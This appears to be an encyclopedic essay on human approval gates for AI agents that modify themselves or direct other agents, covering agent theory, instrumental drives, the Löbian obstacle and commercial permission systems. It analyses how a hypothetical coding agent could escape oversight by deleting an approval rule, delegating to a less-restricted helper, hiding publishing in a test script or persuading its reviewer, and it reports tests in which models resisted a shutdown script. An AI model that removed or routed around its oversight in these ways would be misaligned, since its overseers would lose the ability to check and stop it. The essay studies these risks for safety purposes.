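# Human approval gates for AI agents that modify themselves or act on other agents

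## Agents, overseers and gates: the standard model and what it leaves out

A human approval gate, or human gate, is a point in an AI system's operation where an action, or a change to the system, cannot take effect until a person approves it. Such gates are common in AI agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Today an agent is usually a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. When a coding agent tries to delete a folder, for example, the software around the model can pause, show the user the command and wait for an answer.

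Gates are harder to rely on when an agent acts on itself or on another agent. Some agents can rewrite their own instructions or the file that lists which actions need approval. Some start other agents and assign them work. Such actions can alter the gate itself and the agent's access to its overseer, the person or system with authority to check, correct or stop it. Most of the mathematical theory of agents leaves this out because it treats an agent as acting on the world from outside. This gap is one of the main subjects of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason about themselves and their successors.

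### The standard loop and AIXI

Formal theories of agents usually start from a loop in which the agent takes an action and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that scores how things are going. For a chess program, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

The clearest case is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a standard for machine intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its whole decision rule on one line. With $x_i$ for the observation $o_i$ and the reward $r_i$ of round $i$ taken together, and $a_{1:m}$ for all the actions from round 1 to round $m$, the rule is:

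$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents one complete hypothesis about how the environment works. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that output the observations and rewards $x_{1:m}$ when given the actions $a_{1:m}$, so a program drops out as soon as the history contradicts it. The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ weights each remaining program by its length $\ell(q)$ in bits, which gives short programs most of the total weight. For example, a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and an 11-bit program has half that.

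The expression in square brackets is the total reward from the current round $k$ to the last round $m$. The alternating sums and maxima in front of it look ahead one round at a time, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. Each sum averages over what the environment may return, and each maximum picks the best action in reply. The arg max at the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

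*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity, though other agents may do better in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter reports that an approximation learned Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules beforehand.

In AIXI's formula, each possible environment is a program $q$ that takes actions as inputs and returns observations and rewards. The rule AIXI uses to choose actions is not part of any $q$, so no event in any environment it considers can change that rule. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches a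 screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is computing him. The separation also follows from the mathematics. Every hypothesis $q$ is a computable program and AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis could contain an exact copy of AIXI.

### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also uses the video game comparison, names the player Alexei, and calls agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic. Its second character, Emmy, is an embedded agent because she is part of the world she is trying to change. She differs from Alexei in four ways.

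Alexei affects the game only through the controller, so the game works as a function from button presses to pictures, and he can look for the presses that score best. Emmy has no such well-defined input and output channels, and her choice is itself a fact about her world. If she already knows that she will not take some action, that action has probability zero, and the usual formula for its expected result divides zero by zero. Her world may also contain copies of her. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers two identical AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A dualistic agent betrays because it treats its choice as independent of its twin's, while an agent that models itself as part of the world can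 reason that its copy will choose as it does, and cooperate.

Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one accurate model of it, whereas AIXI weighs every computable environment in full detail. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this limit. It defines an agent as an automaton that the environment simulates, and proves that the finite size of the agent's internal state caps its capacity.

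Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so she can reason about herself and improve herself. Self-modification here means any lasting change that an agent makes to its own code, instructions, memory, tools or weights (the numbers in a trained model that determine how it turns input into output). Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy could be sure that her changes will all help and won't damage her original goals. This leads to the harder problem of how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself.

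Lastly, Emmy is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. Alexei can think of himself as an indivisible atom, but Emmy's parts can break, and someone can alter or copy them. While working on a problem, she may also create other problem-solvers, on purpose or by accident, whose aims may differ from hers. The features overlap because she could not improve herself if she had no parts.

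The theory of such agents is much less complete than the theory of AIXI. The most extreme model is by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises it. The environment computes the agent and may replace it with a new program at every time step. The central quantity is $\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})$, the probability that the environment produces agent $\pi_{t+1}$ next, given all the agents so far. The model covers everything that can happen to Emmy, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

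Wyeth and Hutter tested a more modest repair, applying AIXI's preference for short programs to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. The resulting agent can fail to predict even a trivial environment that returns each action as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to what actually happens approaches zero. An adversary has to pick those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent would ever produce them. They view reflective AIXI, a variant that can consider worlds containing agents like itself, more favourably. But it still assumes unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

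### What comes within the agent's reach

A human supervisor who switches AIXI off or rewrites its code acts on AIXI's program, which the formula leaves out. The loop runs for $m$ rounds, and no action, observation or reward can end it early or replace the arg max. A button that stops the program, or a reviewer who reads the code and decides whether it may keep running, is therefore outside anything the agent can model or touch, along with the rest of the experimenter's equipment. This separation is an assumption in the notation and gives no evidence that a real button would be safe.

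The dualistic model puts the agent's code and off switch out of the agent's reach, but leaves a person who communicates with the agent exposed. Even for AIXI, a teacher who hands out rewards is part of the environment. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain at large in society, and his list of behaviours to investigate before anyone runs the experiment includes manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward.

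An embedded agent can also reach the code and the off switch. The switch is a wire or a running process, the rules about what needs approval are text in a file, and the reviewer is a person reading a screen whose contents the agent may have written. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, call the assumption of a well-delineated agent unrealistic for robots and other systems that are part of the world they interact with. They also point out that a shutdown can succeed and still leave subagents (agents that another agent has created or directs) running, because they "may not get the message".

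An agent that could disable its stop button might have no reason to, and designers can try to make it corrigible, meaning that it has no incentive to prevent correction or shutdown. But the dualistic model leaves out the possibility that an agent could disable the button, so a safety argument based on that model assumes the agent can't, without showing it.

### A coding agent that can change its own rules

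The running example here is a coding agent at a small software company. Besides writing code, it can edit the instructions file it reads at the start of each session, launch helper agents, each with its own instructions, and write to the settings file that lists which actions need a person's approval. One of those actions is publishing to the company's live website.

Suppose a manager asks the agent to make releases faster. The agent could delete the line in the settings file that requires approval for publishing, or it could launch a helper under looser settings and give it the job. Either way, new code reaches customers without human approval. The agent could do this without intending any harm, because waiting for approval does slow releases down.

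An agent that deletes the line is acting on itself. That edit changes what the agent may do in every later session, so a person who approves it is approving a class of future actions without seeing any of them. Launching the helper is acting on another agent. The coding agent and its permissions don't change, but a second system now acts on its behalf, and a reviewer has to ask what that system may do and who checks it. One edit can do both if the helpers read the same settings file, because deleting the line then lifts the restriction on them too.

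An agent can change what it is permitted to do by editing its settings, but not by editing its instructions. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a settings file holds rules that allow an action, forbid it, or require the software to ask first, and the software enforces them whatever the model produces. A separate instructions file shapes what the model tries to do, but not what the software permits. The example agent could write "publishing no longer needs approval" in its instructions, and the software would still stop it at the gate. Changes to the settings file can remove a gate, and Claude Code itself makes such changes in ordinary use. When a user answers a request to run a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the software typically saves a new rule there, which removes the gate for that command in later sessions too.

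### Gates and the protected core

A machine gate works like a human gate, except that a program, a test or another model decides. Claude Code has both. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a Manual mode, which asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. In current versions, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, though Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a single setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that sends eligible requests either to the user, which is the default, or to a reviewer agent. Changing one line of configuration can therefore turn a human gate in Codex into a machine gate, so it matters who can edit the configuration.

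The protected core is the part of a system that the agent cannot write to, and it normally includes the gate and the tests. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent split into an editable "genome", which contains its prompts, tools and skills, and a protected "kernel", which contains the scoring programs, the budget and the gate. The genome covers whatever the agent may legitimately want to change, but nothing that would let it change its own grade. A machine gate in the kernel tests each proposed edit for policy compliance, performance and cost. An edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 waits for a human reviewer.

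The idea is much older than language models. Operating systems contain a reference monitor, a component that checks what programs try to do against a security policy. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives three design requirements for it: it must resist tampering, the programs it controls must not be able to bypass it, and it must be small enough to check completely. The example agent breaks the first requirement when it edits the settings file and the second when it hands publishing to a helper with looser rules.

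Even a gate that the agent cannot touch may approve the wrong thing. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) puts the condition for a sound monitor as

$$\mathsf{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \mathsf{Req}(a)$$

Here $\mathsf{Req}(a)$ is the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as part of the request for action $a$, and $\mathsf{Eff}(S_t, a)$ is the set of effects that the action has in the system's current state $S_t$. Every effect must be part of the request. Suppose the coding agent edits the test script so that it also publishes the site, then asks to run the company's tests. The reviewer sees a routine command and approves it. Nobody has tampered with the gate, but the command also publishes the site, which was not part of the request.

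Commercial coding agents protect their own settings better than the example agent does, though to different degrees. According to OpenAI, Codex's default sandbox makes the project configuration folder and everything in it read-only. Claude Code treats its settings folder as a protected path, and a general rule allowing edits there does not pre-approve them, but Anthropic notes that some modes send these edits to the reviewing model, which can approve them. Strictly speaking, only Codex makes these files a protected core, since Claude Code puts them behind a gate. Both products also have a mode, intended for isolated machines, that removes the protection.

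### How far language-model agents fit the theory

Engineers often describe a language-model agent with the formula Agent = Model + Harness, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and controls when subagents start. *EnvHarness* (2026) says that a harness adds capabilities "without changing the model weights".

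An agent's weights and its harness fit different theories. The weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, often on a provider's servers where its tools cannot reach them, so in this respect the agent resembles Alexei. The harness consists of text and code in files, which coding agents routinely edit, so here the agent resembles Emmy. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, compare seven agent systems by what each can change about itself. All seven can change their own prompts and their tools or skills. Only two, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the paper's own system, Ouroboros, can fully change the core code that runs their later tasks.

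Ouroboros is a useful test of how much separation remains in such a system. By August 2026, one copy had run in public for 161 days while rewriting itself. Users could suggest changes, and the agent decided which to pursue. Its builders still kept some controls outside the agent. A supervisor program reads the operator's stop command before the agent does and then ends the agent's processes, and the agent cannot raise the spending limit with its ordinary tools. AIXI has this separation by definition, but in Ouroboros it depends on how well the engineers built it.

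Language models also depart from the theory because working coding agents do not average over all possible programs, and most receive no reward while they work. Theorems about perfect reward-maximisers therefore do not carry over directly. Meulemans and colleagues see a closer match between language models and their own embedded agents, because both predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. The argument about reach requires only that an agent's tools can write to the files that govern it, so it does not depend on this mathematics. Fixed weights limit how far that argument goes today, but they would not limit it for an agent whose task is to write the training code for the next model.

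## Why an agent that can rewrite itself may remove its own oversight

An agent that can delete a gate, like the coding agent at the software company, still needs a reason to do it. The worry rests on the argument that, for almost any goal, an agent that plans ahead does better if it keeps that goal and nobody interferes with it.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Nobody programs it to protect itself, but it cannot win games without power, so plans that end with someone unplugging it score badly. The argument does not assume that the system wants to live. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains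 that a system is still running in nearly every future where it reaches its goal.

The same reasoning applies to changing the agent's goal. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is to the agent. If someone changed the chess robot's utility function so that it also valued checkers, the robot would play less chess, which is worse according to its original utility function. Omohundro (2013) concludes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would resist the change.

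A human gate is one more source of interference, and the argument extends to it in four steps:

1. The agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. A person at the gate may block the agent's plan before it achieves anything.
3. Unless the agent expects the person's interventions to help its goal, the chance of a block lowers the plan's expected value.
4. An action that reduces that chance therefore raises the expected value, and the agent takes it if it gains more than it costs.

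Omohundro's drives also include self-improvement. Any change the chess robot makes to itself affects every later game, whether it is a better search algorithm or a botched edit that shifts its goal. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also expected them to treat any barrier to a useful change as a problem to solve.

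He allowed that an agent might sometimes change its own goals. It might trim its utility function to save storage, or add a desire for revenge to make its threats credible. It might also accept a new goal under pressure, for example if it has run out of money and a marketer pays it to promote products. In a 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues add the case of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then deal with it. In all these cases, the agent still judges the change by the goals it has before making it.

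### Three ways to value a changed future

Not every agent has to judge changes that way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens when agents value their future in different ways. Its model takes the standard loop of actions and observations and adds a second part to every action. At step $t$ the agent chooses a pair $(\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $\check{a}_t$ is what it does in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is its next policy, the rule that will choose its next action. In a second version of the model, the agent instead chooses its next utility function $u_{t+1}$, which determines its next policy. An agent that chooses the policy or utility function it already has leaves itself unchanged.

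Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of each later step, so the most an agent can collect is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of computing $Q$, the value an agent assigns to an action. With the histories left out, they are:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]$$

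$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $V$ is the value of everything from the next step on. The subscript $t$ on $V$ means that the agent still judges later steps by its present utility function. The superscript shows which policy the agent expects to be using by then.

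The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to come from | Response to the bug | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its current policy | uses it | may come to care only about survival |
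| Ignorant | its present utility function | its current policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it is about to install | leaves it alone | resists correction |

The hedonistic agent can do no better than install the constant function, which yields the maximum score of $1/(1-\gamma)$. After that, chess doesn't affect its score. The agent might not care whether anyone switches it off, or it might care only about staying on. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome, but they warn that an agent of the second kind could be hard to stop.

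The ignorant agent values an action the same regardless of how the action would change the agent itself, so chance may decide what it becomes. Agents built on a dualistic model are typically ignorant in this way. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its own policy, but an ignorant rover would not consider that damage when planning.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that

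$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

for every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches. In words, whatever version is running at step $t$, its next action is as good by the original utility function $u_1$ as the action the original version would have chosen. The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent installed a successor that would act worse, by $u_1$, after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing that successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent would not have done it. The same reasoning then applies to the successor, and so on down the line. The agent may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster, provided the new version serves $u_1$ equally well.

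The result depends on several assumptions. The first version of the agent must optimise perfectly and know which actions modify it and how. The utility function must not depend on self-modifications as such, and the agent must believe that its environment does not depend on them either. The model also excludes changes to the agent by outsiders and tampering with what the agent observes. A realistic chess-playing agent will keep its utility function, but it might still hack the chessboard program to report wins.

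*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent does not act irrationally merely by abandoning its goal, so rationality alone gives it no reason to keep the goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem still holds, because a realistic agent by definition uses its present utility function to choose its successor. But the argument limits how widely the theorem applies, because whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it values the future. A capable planner can value the future in a way that leads it to drop its goal at once, as the hedonistic agent does.

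### Keeping the goal without keeping the gate

The realistic agent is the best behaved of the three, but it is also the one that resists correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist designers who try to replace a mistaken $u_1$. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning.

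The theorem gives even less assurance that an agent will keep a human gate. It preserves performance as measured by $u_1$, so the agent keeps the gate only if $u_1$ gives weight to the gate or the gate helps the agent score well in some other way. The assumption about self-modifications also excludes any utility function that directly scores whether the agent has left its own approval code in place.

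Suppose the coding agent has a release plan worth 100 by its goal if the plan goes through and 0 if the reviewer blocks it, which happens with probability 0.2. Deleting the approval rule subtracts 1 from the outcome's value, for example because it takes extra work.

$$\text{keep the gate: } 0.8 \times 100 = 80 \qquad\qquad \text{remove the gate: } 100 - 1 = 99$$

An agent may remove its approval gate without any change in its goal. Suppose a plan has value $V$ to the agent, the reviewer blocks it with probability $p$, and removing the gate reduces that value by $c$. Removing the gate raises the plan's expected value whenever $pV > c$. If $c$ is 1% of $V$, this happens once the reviewer blocks more than one plan in a hundred. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats the expected loss from blocked plans, $pV$, as a discount that human override imposes on an agent's goal. The discount shrinks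 as vetoes become rarer, so an agent whose plans people nearly always approve gains little from removing the gate.

The calculation assumes that the plans the reviewer blocks are as good as the rest. Suppose a fifth of the agent's plans have a fault that makes them worth $-50$ instead of 100, and the reviewer catches exactly those. The agent then expects $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 50 - 1 = 69$ without the gate and 80 with it, so it does better to keep the gate. Clark limits the argument to "settled" agents, which don't expect human intervention to teach them anything useful about their goal or to catch their mistakes. An agent can be certain of its goal and still want a reviewer who finds its bugs. But this protection depends on the agent's own estimate of how often it errs, so an agent that becomes overconfident loses its reason to keep the reviewer, even if the reviewer is right.

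Clark argues that even an agent whose goal really is human welfare can gain by getting around the few people who hold the veto, although it can't serve that goal by killing people. If the goal adds up welfare across a million people, manipulating five overseers reduces the total by at most the welfare of those five. Clark's result does not apply where the goal forbids manipulation outright, or where everyone counts as worse off under an AI system that answers to nobody.

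In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) found a similar pattern in a model about resources. They divided the universe into regions and asked when an agent would leave alone a region whose state did not matter to it. If the agent can take resources from the region without a lasting loss, it never does worse by taking them, and it does better whenever its best plan elsewhere needs them. The powerful agents in their model will not leave people alone unless their utility functions value the places where people live, and sometimes not even then.

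### Why penalties shift the agent to another route

A penalty for deleting the approval rule can still leave the agent better off avoiding oversight in other ways. Suppose the designers set this penalty at 30. Deleting the rule now yields 69, which is less than the 80 from keeping it. But launching a helper under looser settings yields 98, after deducting 2 for the launch. If the designers penalise that as well, the agent can try to influence the reviewer. Describing the release in a reassuring way might cut the chance of a block from 0.2 to 0.05, which yields $0.95 \times 100 - 1 = 94$, again deducting 1 for the action.

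Each penalty lowers the value of only one route. An agent that picks the best available action then switches to the next-best one, and it uses the gate only when every remaining route is worth less than 80. The designers therefore have to anticipate every route, because the agent can take any they miss.

Penalizing the result deters more workarounds. If the agent's goal assigns a loss of 30 to any release without approval, then deleting the rule and using the helper are both bad choices, and the designers don't have to list them. The agent can still gain by persuading the reviewer, because the release then has approval. Clark describes the extreme case, in which people formally keep a veto but never manage to use it.

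Omohundro foresaw this kind of shift in 2008. He imagined a system designed with a revulsion to changing its own source code. He suggested that it might build other agents to do the computations it could not do itself, or add an interpreted layer, which is new code that runs on top of the old code and that the system can freely edit. A language model with fixed weights and an editable harness has much the same structure.

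Everitt and colleagues had another reason not to rely on penalties. Some self-modifications are useful, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those. Another approach is to make the agent corrigible by changing its goal.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents needs perfect optimisation, and no real system has it. One might hope that a nearly perfect agent would be nearly as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this depends on the type of imperfection. They used the same model of self-modification and considered four:

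- An $\epsilon$-optimiser sometimes chooses a slightly worse action, giving up at most $\epsilon$ in expected value.
- A misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function differs a little from the correct one.
- An ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment. (This is not the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, which overlooks self-modification.)
- An impatient agent discounts the future too steeply.

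Self-modification does not increase the worst possible loss for misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a maximum total utility of 10, a utility function that is off by up to $\epsilon = 0.01$ per step can reduce the total by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$, however long the agent runs. The error does not build up, because such an agent never picks a successor that looks worse according to its own nearly correct knowledge. But the error persists, because an agent that protects its goal also keeps any mistake in it.

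The $\epsilon$-optimiser is different. Tětek and colleagues measure how much value is still attainable from step $t$ onwards and how much of it the agent will miss, which they also use as a stand-in for how misaligned it has become. After repeated self-modification, the expected loss can reach

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss grows exponentially because of discounting. Seen from the first step, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so an agent that tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$ now also tolerates much larger losses later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 2.36 at step 31. By step 45 it reaches 10, the maximum possible loss.

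For example, the first version of an agent may install a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and then does nothing useful. All the value from step 45 on is lost, but the first version discounts that loss to only $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, which is within its tolerance. An $\epsilon$-optimiser that cannot modify itself stays within $\epsilon$ of the best action at every step. If it can modify itself, that limit applies only to the total future value as the first version calculates it.

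These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will decline this far. They note that someone who really cares less about the distant future has lost no more than $\epsilon$. But designers often use discounting because long-range planning is hard to compute, and they still want the system to work a year from now. The model also assumes that nobody can correct the agent. That assumption fails when a human gate is in place, because a reviewer who applies no discount could reject the successor that stops working at step 45, if the reviewer can foresee the failure.

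Apart from discounting, an edit that looks good can also do harm by making learning less reliable. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes how an agent may accept a change because it improves the agent's score on a limited set of test examples, even though the change also widens the range of policies the agent can reach. If that range grows too far, a good score on past examples no longer reliably predicts performance on new ones.

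### Models that do not maximise anything

Nearly everything so far describes an agent that maximises expected utility, which present language models don't clearly do. Programmers don't write a utility function into them. Reinforcement learning does train them with rewards, but Alexander Turner, who led the best-known mathematical work on power-seeking in AI, has argued that trained policies do not in general optimise reward. His theorems concern optimal policies and show that, in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most possible reward functions reveals little about how one particular agent will behave.

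In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion than Omohundro's, even for ideally rational agents. Gallow considers what such an agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. As Clark reports, Gallow finds some bias towards preserving desires and keeping choices open, but no better than even odds that the agent will choose to promote its own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals at once, possibly including respect for human preferences. Self-preservation might then serve one goal and conflict with another, so the argument needs premises about what the goals are and how much each one matters to the agent.

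These objections count against a universal drive. The comparison of 80 with 99 requires much weaker assumptions, because it concerns one plan and one gate. It applies to any system that values finishing a task, gives too little weight to the gate, and can tell that removing the gate would help it finish. The system doesn't need consistent preferences across all possible outcomes, or any view about its own survival.

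There is some evidence that language models can behave this way. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) managed to keep solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply with the shutdown request eliminated the resistance in the three leading models they tried.

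Thorstad is right that this was a single task with little at stake, and that most of the thirteen models give little sign of widespread resistance. The results are better explained by a model trying to finish its assignment than by one with a settled drive to survive. But trying to finish an assignment can be enough to lead an agent to remove an approval gate, as with the manager's request for faster releases.

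The lack of true maximisers also weakens the case for leaving self-modifying agents unsupervised. The proof that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself requires perfect optimisation and full knowledge of what each change will do. A language model has neither, so the proof doesn't guarantee that its successors will share its goal, though the model may also lack the strong incentives the theory describes.

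## Why an agent cannot simply prove its next version safe

One alternative to a human gate is to let an agent change itself only when it can prove that the change is good. The theorem about realistic agents assumed that an agent knows what each change to itself will do, and a proof could provide that knowledge without a human reviewer. This rule works for some changes but fails for the most important kind, in which an agent hands its decisions to a successor that reasons better than it does.

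### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the standard example of such an agent, which he described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function $u$.

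The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code and tries to prove a "target theorem" about each one:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}=1),\ Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}=0),\ Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ and $Env(t_1)$ are the states of the machine and its environment at a near-future time $t_1$. The switchbit is a bit that determines whether the rewrite runs, and $\oplus$ means "with this bit set as shown". The theorem is therefore that running the rewrite at $t_1$ has a higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. Once the machine has a proof, it sets the bit and runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

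The option to keep searching includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber could prove that any rewrite the machine accepts is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The machine's proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the first one leads to. Some target theorems may be easy to prove. A rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, for instance, is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install, and the machine can show this without calculating the exact utility of installing it or of searching further.

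The guarantee depends on the machine's axioms. Schmidhuber's optimality result assumes that they are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The machine must also ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber does not consider this a serious drawback, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

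### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

An agent that builds a better version of itself usually cannot foresee what that version will do. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict.

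For an agent that relies on proofs, the obvious reason to trust a successor is the general claim that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ stand for the statement "$T$ proves $P$". The symbol $\vdash$ also means "proves", but describes $T$ from outside. Löb's theorem is:

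$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ anyway. A consistent $T$ cannot even prove "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, and add "$P$ is false" to $T$ as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that $T$ does not prove $P$. It thereby proves its own consistency, because adding "$P$ is false" causes a contradiction only if $T$ proves $P$. But a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the new axiom must have caused a contradiction, which means $T$ proves $P$.

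In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for agents that modify themselves. Suppose the coding agent at the software company works purely by proof:

1. The agent acts only when it has a proof in $T$ that the action is safe for the company's website.
2. It wants to install a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$, but finds proofs faster.
3. It cannot foresee the successor's actions. It knows only that before taking any action $b$, the successor will have proved in $T$ that $b$ is safe.
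4. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "$T$ proves that $b$ is safe" to "$b$ is safe", for every $b$ that the successor might consider.
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ permits this step only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. If $T$ is sound, it has no such proof for an unsafe action, so the agent cannot establish the general claim.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The successor uses the same rules of reasoning as the agent, so trusting the successor's reasoning would require the agent to approve its own, which it cannot do. The agent could still check each of the successor's actions, but it would then have to find every proof itself, so a faster successor would be no use.

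This obstacle does not apply to every rewrite. If the agent can prove that a new version will take the same actions, only sooner, it doesn't have to determine whether those actions are safe. The obstacle arises when the new version will make decisions that the old one cannot predict.

A similar problem arises outside arithmetic, in the standard logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model what an agent knows and believes. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two new logics that avoid the inconsistency.

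### Partial ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their subject "tiling agents". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a property as tiling if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it later. The property then repeats over time, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

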